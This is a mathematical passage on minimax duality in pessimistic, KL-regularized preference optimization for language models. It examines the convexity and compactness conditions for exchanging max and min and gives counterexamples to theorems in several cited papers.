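On the reward side, recall that the value term is linear in r and the preference loss is convex. The loss is convex because each comparison contributes a term log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between two scores, and the second derivative of this term, σ(d) · σ(−d), is positive. Therefore

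φ(π, α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂) ≤ α · φ(π, r₁) + (1 − α) · φ(π, r₂)

for any two rewards and every policy. This gives Fan's condition immediately if the averaged reward belongs to R. If it does not, the inequality is still true, but the adversary cannot choose the reward on the left.

Liu and colleagues make the missing premise an explicit assumption. Their Assumption 5.5 requires R to be a compact topological space and φ to be convex-like on R. They point out that the second requirement depends on the reward class as well as on φ, and that any convex class satisfies it. They give two examples of convex classes:

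- A linear class scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The average of two such rewards is the reward with averaged weights, so the class is convex if the set of permitted weights is. Requiring all scores to lie between 0 and some bound R_max keeps it convex.
- A Lipschitz class contains the functions whose scores for two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. If two rewards respect this limit, so does their average.

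The Lipschitz example requires the class to contain every function that satisfies the Lipschitz bound for the given K. A family of networks that each satisfy the bound is only a subset of that class, and a subset of a convex set need not be convex.

Lemma C.1 then proves that the two values are equal by checking each of Fan's hypotheses. The proof also uses the properties that R is Hausdorff and that φ is continuous in the reward, neither of which Assumption 5.5 includes. Both hold if the distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their scores. φ is continuous under this distance because changing each score by at most ε changes the value term by at most 2ηε and the preference loss by at most 2ε. R must then be compact under the same distance, which is a real restriction.

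### Convex functions, convex classes and convex-like objectives

Convexity of φ in the reward does not by itself make the exchange valid. Whether φ is convex depends only on its formula, so no choice of R can change it. The set R is convex if it contains the averages of its members, whatever φ may be. Being convex-like is a property of φ and R together. The two-response game, still without preference loss or baseline, shows that one of these properties can hold without the others. In every row, φ is a convex function of the reward.

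| Reward class | Convex class? | φ convex-like? | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| all (t, 1 − t) | yes | yes | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | no | yes | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) | no | no | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | no | no | 0.120 |

For the class with (½, ½), φ is not convex-like, because averaging two rewards with weights ¾ and ¼ gives (0.75, 0.25), and none of the three rewards is at or below this average on both responses. The class still has no gap, so Fan's condition, though sufficient for the exchange, is not necessary.

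How far can a class depart from convexity and still satisfy Assumption 5.5? For a single prompt the condition reduces to one inequality. Let g be the difference between the averaged reward and the candidate r₃, that is, g = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂ − r₃. The KL terms cancel, and the policy that tests the condition hardest always gives the response where g is lowest. So r₃ works exactly when

η · (E_base[g] − min g) ≤ α · L(r₁) + (1 − α) · L(r₂) − L(r₃).

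The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if g attains its minimum at every response the baseline can give. The right side is the improvement in fit, so r₃ can differ from the average only to the extent that it fits the comparisons better.

Suppose r₁ and r₂ both have the smallest preference loss in the class. No r₃ can fit better, so both sides must be zero. If the baseline gives every response positive probability, g must be constant, and r₃ must equal the average up to a shift of all scores. Assumption 5.5 then requires the best-fitting rewards to form a convex set, up to such shifts. These rewards matter most for overoptimization because they fit the preference data equally well.

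A nonconvex class can more easily be convex-like when the baseline gives only some of the responses. In the toy case with a, b and c, take the rewards (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 5), which fit the data equally well. With "always a" as the baseline, a class of just these two rewards is convex-like, because (5, 0, 0) agrees with every average on a and is no higher on c. The same class is not convex-like with π_ref as the baseline, so for a nonconvex class it matters that Liu and colleagues state Assumption 5.5 with π_ref. Even "always a" does not make every small class convex-like. If there were a fourth response d, and one reward favoured c over d while the other favoured d over c by the same amount, neither reward would be as low as their average on both c and d.

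### A theorem for a finite set of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the exchange with a class that is not convex. They train a language model so that its implied reward β · log(π/π_ref) matches the scores of an explicit reward model, a procedure they call distillation. Because a single reward model may be wrong, they also define a set S = {r¹, …, rᵏ} of plausible ones and seek the policy that solves

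max over π of [ min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) } ].

This is the max-min problem with π_ref as the baseline and no preference loss. The comparisons enter only through the choice of S.

According to their Theorem 2, the solution to the max-min problem is the policy with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among the k KL-optimal policies, one for each reward model in S. The proof justifies exchanging maximum and minimum by describing the objective as "linear in r_tgt and convex in π", where r_tgt is the reward. The objective is actually concave in π, as the exchange requires. After the exchange, the closed form turns the inner maximum into β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), and minimizing over S gives the result.

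Linearity justifies exchanging the maximum and minimum only if S is convex, or at least convex-like. A finite set with two rewards that differ by more than a shift is not convex, and the paper makes no other assumption that would justify the exchange. One figure caption allows for infinitely many policies, but an infinite set can also fail to contain the averages of its members.

The two-reward example is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Let S contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1 and a uniform π_ref. The two KL-optimal policies assign the first response probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Both have KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.120, so the theorem would make either one a solution. But the policy with 0.731 scores 0.158 − 0.5 = −0.342 under (0, 1), where 0.5 is the reference policy's expected reward. The reference policy scores 0 under both rewards, so the theorem's solution has a lower worst-case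 score than no training.

This conflicts with what Fisch and colleagues want from pessimism. They explain that a very rich S should keep the policy close to π_ref, because for any departure, S contains a reward model that penalizes it. This is true of the max-min problem, and in the example two opposed reward models are enough to make π_ref the solution. But π_ref is not among the theorem's candidates, because it is KL-optimal only for a reward that scores all responses equally.

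The theorem holds for some finite sets. It holds trivially when there is only one reward model. With several, the selected policy solves the max-min problem if its own reward model is also the one under which its expected reward improves least over that of π_ref. The policy and reward model then form a saddle point, because neither the developer nor the adversary can do better by changing only their own choice. For example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3) both favour a, but by different amounts. The theorem selects the KL-optimal policy of (0.5, 0.3), which gives a probability 0.55. This policy solves the max-min problem because its expected reward exceeds that of π_ref by 0.01 under (0.5, 0.3) and by 0.05 under (1, 0). With two responses, the theorem fails exactly when some reward models favour a, others favour b, and none is indifferent. Adding all weighted averages of the reward models to S would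 make the exchange valid in general.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimize the distillation loss to the closest reward model in S, plus γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Their Proposition 4 shows that this amounts to replacing S with a larger set S_γ, which includes all rewards whose score differences lie within a mean squared distance λ of those of some model in S. For a single reward model, S_γ is a filled ellipsoid in the space of score differences, so the pessimistic version of distillation satisfies the convexity condition. With several reward models, S_γ is a union of such sets, which need not be convex.

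The example has one. We can describe each reward by a's lead over b, which is +1 or −1 for the two models in S. If training always compares a with b, the loss as a function of the policy's implied lead d is the smaller of (1 − d)² and (1 + d)², plus γ times the KL term. Near d = 0 the KL term is flat, while the distillation loss falls steadily as d moves away from 0 in either direction. The minimum is therefore never at d = 0, however large γ is, so the policy's implied lead always favors a or b. At γ = 0.01, the largest value in the experiments with annealed γ, the lead is 0.999 instead of 1.

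Fisch and colleagues ran experiments with an ensemble that could contain this kind of conflict. They trained five reward models on summarization data in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the comparisons, depending on the model, so that the models would differ in their preference for length. The ensemble method did well when the policy's training data favoured short summaries. They found that the policy then tended to match reward models with the opposite bias, and that it matched different models on different examples. They scored policies by the average reward under a separate "oracle" reward model. These results are evidence that the ensemble loss is useful, but they do not test whether the resulting policy has the best worst case over the five models, the property claimed in Theorem 2.

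## Compactness and whether a minimizing reward exists

Fan's theorem assumes a compact reward class. Preference training needs this assumption both to help make the max-min and min-max values equal and to guarantee that some reward attains the min-max value. A compact policy set can also make the values equal, but it cannot guarantee a minimizing reward. Without one, there is no reward to put into the formula for the KL-optimal policy π_r.

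When finitely many scores describe a reward, a class of rewards is compact if it is bounded and closed. A class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Without a bound, a minimum may not exist. For example, e^(−t) over all t ≥ 0 comes arbitrarily close to 0 but never equals it, so 0 is the infimum (the largest number that no value falls below) but not a minimum.

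### One compact side is enough for equal values

Sion's theorem requires only one player's set to be compact, and it can be either player's. Delatte's version assumes that the minimizing player's set is compact. Reversing the sign of the payoff and swapping the players gives the version in which the maximizing player's set is compact.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and, in practice, a length limit, so it has finitely many possible prompts and responses. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities that add up to 1 for each prompt, and the set of all such lists is closed and bounded. The KL divergence is finite and continuous on this set as long as π_ref gives every permitted response a positive probability. The penalized objective φ is therefore continuous and concave in the policy, and continuous and convex in the reward. By Sion's theorem,

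max over π of [ inf over r in R of φ(π, r) ] = inf over r in R of [ max over π of φ(π, r) ]

for every convex reward class R, whether or not it is bounded or closed.

The max-min problem has a solution here. A policy's worst-case value is an infimum of continuous functions of π, so it is upper semicontinuous and attains its maximum on the compact set of policies. The min-max problem may have no solution, because the assumptions so far don't guarantee that any reward attains the outer infimum.

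### The three-response example without a bound

The toy case from Liu and colleagues, in which a beats b in the only comparison, has exactly this defect when rewards are unbounded. Keep "always a" as the baseline, and take a uniform reference policy to simplify the arithmetic. Let u be a's lead over b and v its lead over c. After substituting the KL-optimal policy, the min-max problem is to minimize

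ηβ · log[(1 + e^(−u/β) + e^(−v/β))/3] + log(1 + e^(−u)).

Increasing either lead always lowers this expression. It approaches its infimum, −ηβ · log 3, only as both leads grow without limit.

The max-min value is the same number. The policy "always a" matches the baseline, so its value term is −β · log 3 under every reward, and the adversary can only reduce the preference loss towards 0. Any other policy gives b or c a positive probability, and the adversary can then lower φ without limit by lowering that response's score. So "always a" solves the max-min problem, but it is not KL-optimal for any finite reward, because π_r weights each reference probability by exp(r/β) > 0 and therefore gives b and c positive probability.

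A reward that comes close to the infimum can still produce a policy whose worst case is minus infinity. With η = β = 1, the objective at the reward (10, 0, 0) is only 0.00014 above the infimum, and the KL-optimal policy for that reward chooses a with probability 99.99%. But the policy still gives b and c positive probability, and the penalty on either can be arbitrarily large. The policy is almost perfect under the true rewards, so the infinite worst case is a fault of the reward class.

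If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the leads cannot exceed R. The minimizing reward is (R, 0, 0), and its KL-optimal policy chooses a with probability e^(R/β)/(e^(R/β) + 2).

| Bound R (η = β = 1) | Min-max value | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.234 | 0.576 |
| 5 | −1.079 | 0.987 |
| 10 | −1.0985 | 0.9999 |
| none | −1.0986, not attained | 1 in the limit |

Liu and colleagues report the solution "always a", which corresponds to the last row, but their theorems assume rewards between 0 and R. At R = 1, the policy covered by the theorems still gives b and c a combined probability of 42%.

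In this example, the policy depends only on the ratio R/β, and the paper's main guarantee sets β to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If R = 1 and the data contain 100 comparisons, all won by a against b, then β = 0.1 and a gets 99.99%. The limit on rewards therefore matters less as the data grow. A very large R would make the limit harmless even with few comparisons, but it would also loosen the guarantee's error bound, which contains the factor (1 + e^R)². This factor is 14 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5.

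### Unbounded classes and the choice of baseline

Mei and colleagues use an unbounded class of rewards. A reward need only average zero under the calibration policy, so sums and multiples of rewards in the class are also in the class. The class is therefore a linear subspace, which is convex and closed but not compact.

Their Lemma 1 assumes that a minimizing reward r̂ exists and uses convexity to prove that r̂ and its KL-optimal policy form a saddle point. Theorem 2, their guarantee for the offline method, also assumes that the weights of r̂ have norm at most C. This bound applies only to r̂. If it applied to every reward in the class, a minimizer would always exist. As stated, the theorem does not apply when no reward attains the infimum, as in the three-response example with "always a" as the calibration policy.

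With finitely many responses, a calibration policy that can produce all of them rules this out. The argument goes as follows for a single prompt:

1. Start from any reward in the class and add t · d, where d is another member of the class, not zero everywhere, and t grows.
2. Since d averages to zero and every response has positive calibration probability, d is positive for at least one response.
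3. The quantity β · log Z_r then grows at least in proportion to t, while the preference loss cannot fall below 0. The objective therefore rises without limit.
4. A convex function of finitely many scores that eventually rises in every direction has a minimum.

With several prompts, there are also directions that raise all scores for one prompt and lower all scores for another. If the overall average stays at zero, these directions leave the objective unchanged, so they are harmless.

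Take the three responses again, with η = β = 1 and unbounded rewards, but let the calibration policy be uniform. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

π(a) − ⅓ = ⅓ − π(b) = σ(−u) and π(c) = ⅓,

where u is again a's lead over b. The solution is π = (8/15, 2/15, 5/15), or 53%, 13% and 33%. The minimizing reward puts a ahead of b by log 4 = 1.39 and ahead of c by log 1.6 = 0.47, so both leads are finite.

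This policy gives c exactly its calibration probability of ⅓, even though c is the worst response. The data contain no comparison with c, so the score of c enters φ only through the term η · (π(c) − ⅓) · r(c). If π(c) differed from ⅓, an adversary with unbounded rewards could make this term arbitrarily negative. When the class contains all rewards, the same holds for every response that appears in no comparison.

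Mei and colleagues suggest two calibration policies for offline training: the reference policy and the distribution of preferred answers in the data. A minimizer exists with the reference policy because it gives every permitted response a positive probability. The distribution of preferred answers generally leaves no minimizer, because it gives zero probability to any response that never wins a comparison. Lowering such a response's score keeps the calibration average at zero, reduces Z_r and never increases the preference loss. If the class contains all rewards with average zero, no reward attains the infimum when π_ref can produce even one such response, which a language model always can.

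Both groups nevertheless chose preferred answers for their offline experiments with language models. Mei and colleagues used the correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. Liu and colleagues trained for only one or two passes over the data, so their policies stopped well short of any limit, but the loss they were minimizing may have had no minimizer among policies of the form π_r.

### Compact reward classes

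If R is compact and φ is lower semicontinuous in the reward, a minimizing reward exists. The min-max problem minimizes, over rewards, the maximum of φ over policies. A maximum of lower semicontinuous functions is lower semicontinuous, and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set.

With finitely many prompts and responses, the class of all rewards with scores from 0 to R, including both endpoints, is a closed cube, which is convex and compact. If scores had to lie strictly between 0 and R, the class would lack (R, 0, 0), and again no reward would attain the infimum in the three-response example. A network with a sigmoid output has this open range, and its weights would have to diverge for its scores to reach 0 or R.

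The class of linear rewards is compact if the weights lie in a closed and bounded set. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, as Mei and colleagues assume, moving the weights by a distance ε changes every score by at most ε. Convergent weights therefore give convergent rewards, so the class is compact because the set of weights is. This holds even with infinitely many responses, because finitely many weights determine the whole reward.

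Compactness is harder to establish for the Lipschitz class because Liu and colleagues treat prompts and responses as points in closed, bounded subsets of Euclidean space, which may be infinite. On an infinite domain, bounded scores are not enough for compactness. For example, the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 all take values between 0 and 1. But if the distance between two functions is their largest difference, xⁿ and xᵐ are at least ¼ apart whenever m ≥ 2n, so no subsequence converges.

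The Arzelà–Ascoli theorem excludes such sequences by requiring a common Lipschitz constant K. The slope of xⁿ at 1 is n, so no single K works for all n. With a common K, there is a finite grid with a point within ε/K of every input. Two rewards that agree to within ε on the grid then differ by at most 3ε anywhere, so finitely many scores describe each reward to any desired accuracy. The class is also closed, because limits of its functions satisfy the same bounds.

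The statistical guarantee for the max-min problem already assumes something similar, that some finite list of rewards comes within ε = 1/(6(1 + e^R)N) of every member of the class, where N is the dataset size. A closed class that meets this condition for every N is compact. If the guarantee is meant to hold for all N, assuming compactness therefore adds only the requirement that the class be closed.

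### Infinitely many responses

Without a length limit, there are infinitely many possible texts and the policy set is no longer compact. For example, if each policy in a sequence always gives a single response, and each response is longer than the last, the probability moves to longer and longer texts, so no subsequence converges to a policy.

The KL penalty compensates for this if rewards lie between 0 and R. The reference policy has no penalty, so its expected reward minus penalty is never below 0. For a policy whose divergence from π_ref is above R/β, this value is always below 0, so the developer can discard that policy. The remaining policies cannot put much probability on texts that are very rare under π_ref. At R = 5 and β = 1, for example, a set of texts with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under π_ref can have a probability of at most about 2.5%. This keeps probability from shifting to ever longer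 texts, and the remaining policies form a convex and compact set.

*Minimax theorems and saddling transformations* generalizes Sion's theorem to sets that need not be compact, provided that, for some fixed choice by one player, the other player's choices that achieve any given payoff level lie within a compact set. If the adversary fixes the reward that scores everything 0, the policies that achieve a given level are those whose KL divergence is below some number.

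Sion's theorem also requires φ to be upper semicontinuous in the policy. This needs checking when responses form a continuum, because the KL divergence is not continuous there. For example, let π_ref be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let πₙ be uniform on every second one of 2n equal strips of that interval. Each πₙ has a divergence of log 2 from π_ref. As n grows, the average of any continuous reward under πₙ approaches its average under π_ref, so πₙ converges to π_ref, whose divergence is 0. The divergence can drop at a limit in this way, but it cannot jump up. Since it enters φ with a minus sign, φ can only jump up, which upper semicontinuity permits.

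Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues permit have infinite KL divergence from π_ref. For example, π_ref might give response n (n = 1, 2, 3, …) probability 2⁻ⁿ while π gives it probability proportional to 1/n². The terms of the KL sum then shrink only like 1/n, so the sum diverges. If responses form a continuum and π_ref has a density, every policy that always gives the same response has infinite divergence. Their error bound includes the divergence of the policy they compare with the learned one, so the bound is infinite when that policy is one of these.

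Once the developer drops the policies with infinite KL divergence, Fan's theorem needs no notion of limit for the remaining policies, so jumps in the divergence do not affect it. Its proof uses the compactness of R to pick out finitely many policies. Kneser had proved a similar theorem in 1952, also requiring compactness on only one side, for payoffs that are linear in both choices.

Fan's theorem also allows a choice of which notion of convergence to use for rewards. This helps with text, where the set of possible responses is countable. If there are infinitely many responses, the class of all rewards with scores from 0 to R is not compact when distance is the largest difference between scores, because the rewards that score one response R and all others 0 are all at distance R from each other. But the class is compact if convergence means only that the score of each response converges.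 φ remains continuous in the reward, because any fixed policy gives nearly all its probability to finitely many responses. The exchange is therefore valid for this whole class, without a Lipschitz condition.

Some compactness is hard to avoid in infinite dimensions, however. In *Maximinimax, Minimax, and Antiminimax Theorems and a Result of R. C. James*, Simons (1972) considers payoffs that are linear in both choices. Suppose one player chooses from a bounded convex set X on which every continuous linear function attains its supremum. Simons proves that the two orders then give the same value against every convex, equicontinuous set of opposing choices (in a normed space, every bounded convex set). Conversely, if X is complete and the two orders agree against all such sets, X must be weakly compact. So if a complete X is not weakly compact, the two orders may still agree against some of these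 sets, but not against all of them.

### A game without a value

Convexity and compactness together do not guarantee equal values if the payoff jumps in the wrong way. Sion and Philip Wolfe published the standard example in 1957. The maximizing player picks a number x from 0 to 1, and the minimizing player picks a number y from the same interval. The payoff is

- −1 if x < y < x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
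- 1 otherwise.

Both players may randomize. The probability distributions on the interval form a convex, compact set, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, yet the max-min value is 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7.

The maximizing player can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability. The minimizing player can hold the payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can do better when moving first.

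The game has no value because of the two lines on which the payoff is 0. At x = 0, the payoff is −1 for y just below ½, 0 at y = ½ and 1 for y just above ½, so it is neither lower nor upper semicontinuous. Changing the payoff to −1 on both lines, or to 1 on both, makes it semicontinuous, and the game then has a value.

The penalized objective has no jumps of this kind, because the logistic preference loss changes smoothly with the scores. A loss that counted misranked comparisons would jump at ties. If it counted ties as errors, it would not be lower semicontinuous, and even a compact class might contain no minimizing reward.

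## From equal values to the same policy

When the reward class is convex and compact, the max-min and min-max problems have the same value, and some reward r̂ attains it in the min-max problem. Training returns a policy that is a best response to r̂. The pessimistic guarantee applies to this policy only if the policy also solves the max-min problem, which equal values alone do not ensure.

### A best response that does not solve the max-min problem

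One example is the game with two responses, all rewards of the form (t, 1 − t), no preference loss or baseline, and β = 0. A policy that gives the first response probability p scores p · t + (1 − p) · (1 − t).

Both orders of maximum and minimum give ½, as they did with β = 1. The policy's worst case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = ½. The best value against a reward is now the larger of t and 1 − t, which is lowest at t = ½.

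The gap is therefore zero. But the minimizing reward, (½, ½), gives both responses the same score, so every policy is a best response to it. Only the fair coin toss solves the max-min problem. A developer who computes (½, ½) and then picks an arbitrary best response may choose "always a", which scores 0 if the true reward is (0, 1).

The same problem occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy must maximize one reward while keeping another above a threshold. A standard method adds the constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier, and searches for the best multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this involves no duality gap, yet the best multiplier "may be uninformative about the optimal policy". According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), this is because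 the set of policies that maximize the weighted objective at the best multiplier differs from the set that solve the constrained problem. For example, suppose a developer wants response a as often as possible but must give b at least half the time. If p is the probability of a, the best multiplier is 1, and the weighted objective p + 1 · (½ − p) equals ½ for every p. Always giving a therefore maximizes the weighted objective, even though it violates the constraint.

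A KL penalty of any positive weight removes the ambiguity, because every reward then has exactly one best response. For (½, ½) that response is π_ref, which is the coin toss in this game. The method also works when π_ref is not the solution. If π_ref assigns probability 0.8 to a and β = 0.1, the minimizing reward becomes (0.431, 0.569). The best response is again the coin toss, because b's higher score exactly offsets its lower probability under π_ref.

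The pessimistic guarantee does not require the penalty. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, β only adds a term to the error bound, and that term would disappear at β = 0. They include the penalty so that they can exchange the maximum and minimum and write the policy in closed form.

### Saddle points

A policy π̂ and a reward r̂ form a saddle point if neither player gains by changing its choice alone:

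φ(π, r̂) ≤ φ(π̂, r̂) ≤ φ(π̂, r) for every policy π and every reward r in R.

At a saddle point (π̂, r̂), φ(π̂, r̂) is both the worst-case value of π̂ and the best value that any policy achieves against r̂. The max-min value is therefore at least φ(π̂, r̂), and the min-max value is at most φ(π̂, r̂). Since the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, both equal φ(π̂, r̂), so π̂ solves the max-min problem and r̂ solves the min-max problem. With β = 0, the coin toss and (½, ½) form a saddle point, but "always a" and (½, ½) do not, because the adversary would gain by switching to (0, 1).

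The right-hand inequality also limits overoptimization. Suppose the true reward r* belongs to R. Applying the inequality to r* and rearranging gives

[advantage of π̂ over the baseline under r̂] − [its advantage under r*] ≤ [L(r*) − L(r̂)]/η.

So r̂ can overstate the policy's advantage only to the extent that it fits the comparisons better than the true reward does. Mei and colleagues use this step to bound the error of their offline method, although their printed version has the two losses in the wrong order. The limit on overstatement can fail if the pair is not a saddle point. Under (½, ½), "always a" appears to earn 0.5 but may truly earn 0, and the example has no preference loss to account for the difference.

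### Splitting the duality gap

Theorem 5.6 of Liu and colleagues states that if R satisfies their Assumption 5.5 (R is compact and φ is convex-like) and the reward r̂ solves the min-max problem, then the KL-optimal policy of r̂ solves the max-min problem. The proof starts with such an r̂ and a policy π̂ that solves the max-min problem, without assuming that they are related.

1. The min-max value is max over π of φ(π, r̂), and the max-min value is min over r of φ(π̂, r). By Fan's theorem, the difference between them is zero.
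2. Adding and subtracting φ(π̂, r̂) splits this difference into two parts: [max over π of φ(π, r̂) − φ(π̂, r̂)] + [φ(π̂, r̂) − min over r of φ(π̂, r)].
3. Neither part can be negative, since a maximum is at least as large as any single value and a minimum is at most as large. Their sum is zero, so both are zero.
4. Because the left part is zero, π̂ is a best response to r̂.
5. The KL penalty makes the best response unique, so π̂ must be π_r̂, the KL-optimal policy of r̂. Therefore π_r̂ solves the max-min problem.

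Step 4 still holds at β = 0, where the coin toss is a best response to (½, ½). Step 5 fails because "always a" is also a best response.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same split for games between two policies, each with its own KL penalty. It defines the duality gap of a learned pair of policies as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. A player's exploitability is how much its opponent could gain by playing a best response to it.

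The best response is unique only on prompts that have positive probability in the distribution over which φ averages. The max-min problem does not constrain the policy on other prompts, because changing the policy there does not change φ. Theorem 5.6 still holds, because π_r̂ and π̂ need to agree only on prompts with positive probability.

The proof also shows that when the gap is zero, all minimizing rewards have the same KL-optimal policy, so they can differ only by a constant added to all scores for a prompt. If two rewards both attain the min-max value but have different KL-optimal policies, the gap is therefore positive. This happens in the class with only (1, 0) and (0, 1), where both rewards are minimizing but each favours a different response.

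The adversary's choice is not unique in the same way, because φ has no term that acts on rewards as the KL penalty acts on policies. In the earlier three-response example with a uniform calibration policy, the score of c cancels out of φ at the solution, so a worst-case reward for the solution policy can give c any score. Only one of those scores, up to a shift, belongs to a reward that solves the min-max problem. A developer who solved the max-min problem directly would therefore know the policy but could not recover r̂ from an arbitrary worst-case reward.

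### A direct proof with Danskin's theorem

Mei and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a minimax theorem. They start with r̂ and its KL-optimal policy π̂ and show directly that the pair is a saddle point (Lemma 1). The left-hand inequality holds by the definition of π̂, so only the right-hand one needs a proof.

Let M(r) be the maximum of φ(π, r) over policies, the function that r̂ minimizes. Changing r changes both the score of the current best policy and which policy is best. Danskin's theorem (1967) shows that the second change does not affect M to first order. If π̂ is the unique best response to r̂, the gradient of M at r̂ equals the gradient of φ(π̂, r) at r̂ with π̂ held fixed.

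For the KL-regularized objective, a short calculation confirms this. For one prompt, the derivative of β · log Z_r with respect to the score of response a is π_r(a), and the derivative of the expected reward of a fixed policy with respect to that score is the probability that the policy gives a. The two agree when the fixed policy is π_r. The proof then takes four steps:

1. For fixed π̂, φ is convex in the reward, so it lies above its tangent at r̂: φ(π̂, r) ≥ φ(π̂, r̂) + ⟨gradient of φ(π̂, ·) at r̂, r − r̂⟩. The angle brackets denote the sum of products of corresponding entries.
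2. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of M at r̂ can replace the gradient in step 1.
3. Since r̂ minimizes M over a convex set, a small step from r̂ towards any other reward in R cannot lower M to first order. So ⟨gradient of M at r̂, r − r̂⟩ ≥ 0.
4. Therefore φ(π̂, r) ≥ φ(π̂, r̂) for every r in R.

This proof makes three assumptions: differentiability, a convex reward set and an attained minimum.

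The logistic preference loss makes φ differentiable in the reward, and the unique best response makes M differentiable. At β = 0, M is the larger of t and 1 − t, which has a kink at t = ½. Its slope is −1 to the left, where the best response is "always b", and 1 to the right, where it is "always a". For a fixed policy, the slope of φ in t is 2p − 1. Step 4 requires this slope to be zero at t = ½, which is true only for the coin toss, p = ½.

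The reward set must be convex because step 3 moves a short way from one reward towards another. Suppose the set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and β = 1. Moving from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) would initially lower M at a rate of 0.462, but the set contains no rewards in between. M is 0.620 at both rewards, so (1, 0) is a minimizer of M. With the policy fixed at π̂, however, switching from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers φ from 0.620 to 0.158, so π̂ and (1, 0) do not form a saddle point.

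The minimum must be attained because otherwise there is no r̂ at which to take a gradient.

Each proof covers cases that the other does not. The proof by Mei and colleagues applies to their unbounded reward class whenever a minimizer exists, but Liu and colleagues' theorem excludes that class because it requires compactness. Only Liu and colleagues' theorem covers the nonconvex class made up of the rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The saddle point for this class pairs the reward (0, 0) with the coin toss, since the coin toss scores 0 under that reward and 0.5 under the other two.

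### A bound for a positive gap

Liu and colleagues state their theorem only for a zero gap, but two ingredients of their proof also give a bound when the gap is positive. One is the split in step 2 of their argument. The other is the identity behind their uniqueness lemma, by which any policy π scores exactly ηβ · KL(π ‖ π_r) below the best response to r. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues state the bound, which follows in three steps:

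1. The two parts of the split add up to δ, and neither is negative, so the left part is at most δ: max over π of φ(π, r̂) − φ(π̂, r̂) ≤ δ.
2. By the identity, the left part equals ηβ · KL(π̂ ‖ π_r̂), averaged over prompts.
3. Dividing by ηβ gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π_r̂) ≤ δ/(ηβ),

where π̂ is the max-min policy and π_r̂ is the min-max policy.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) contains a closely related identity for a game between two language models, each rewarded for producing the preferred response and each subject to a KL penalty. When a policy π plays against the equilibrium policy, its score is below the equilibrium value by exactly β times the KL divergence of π from the equilibrium policy. The paper uses this identity in the opposite direction, to show that a policy close to equilibrium has a small duality gap.

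The class with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows that the bound can be exact. With η = β = 1, the gap is 0.120, and the min-max policy for (1, 0) gives a probability 0.731. The KL divergence from the coin toss, which is the max-min policy, to this policy is

½ · log(0.5/0.731) + ½ · log(0.5/0.269) = 0.120.

Both sides are equal because the coin toss scores the same under both rewards. The right part of the split is therefore zero, and the left part is the whole gap.

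The bound can also be loose, and a positive gap does not always mean a different policy. If we add the reward (0.55, 0.55) to the class, it solves the min-max problem with a value of 0.55, while the max-min value stays at 0.5. The gap is 0.05, so the bound allows a KL divergence of 0.05. But the KL-optimal policy for the new reward is still the coin toss, so the actual divergence is zero.

Numerical errors add to the gap in the bound. If a computation returns a reward r′ with M(r′) within ε of the min-max value, the same steps give KL(π̂ ‖ π_r′) ≤ (δ + ε)/(ηβ). Likewise, a policy whose worst case is within ε of the max-min value has a divergence of at most (δ + ε)/(ηβ) from π_r̂.

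The last fact fills a small gap in the proof of Theorem 5.6, which assumes that some policy solves the max-min problem. This assumption needs an argument when there are infinitely many responses. If δ = 0 and a sequence of policies has worst-case values approaching the max-min value, then the policies' divergence from π_r̂ goes to zero, so they converge to π_r̂. When rewards are bounded, the worst-case value of π_r̂ is at least the limit of the policies' worst-case values, so π_r̂ attains the max-min value.

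### What a small β does to the bound

The weight β appears in the denominator and also affects the gap itself. When the class contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) and η = 1, then at every β the bound is exact and the max-min policy is the coin toss.

| β | Gap δ | δ/β, equal to the KL divergence | Probability of a under the min-max policy for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.731 |
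| 0.1 | 0.431 | 4.31 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 49.3 | almost exactly 1 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.01, the gap grows about fourfold and the divergence about 400-fold. At β = 10 the two policies nearly agree, but only because the strong penalty keeps both near π_ref.

By Pinsker's inequality, the bound implies that for a single prompt, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most √(δ/(2ηβ)). In the row with β = 1, this limit is 0.245, and the actual difference is 0.231. Once δ reaches 2ηβ, the limit is at least 1, so any two policies satisfy it.

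That threshold can be very low. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 in their main experiments, and β = 0.01 for one of their two series of models. With these values, a gap of 0.0001 is enough to make the bound uninformative. In their theory, η and β each shrink roughly like 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows. The product ηβ therefore shrinks roughly like 1/N, and the gap must shrink faster than that for the bound to show that the two policies converge. When the gap is exactly zero, the two policies are identical, however small β is.

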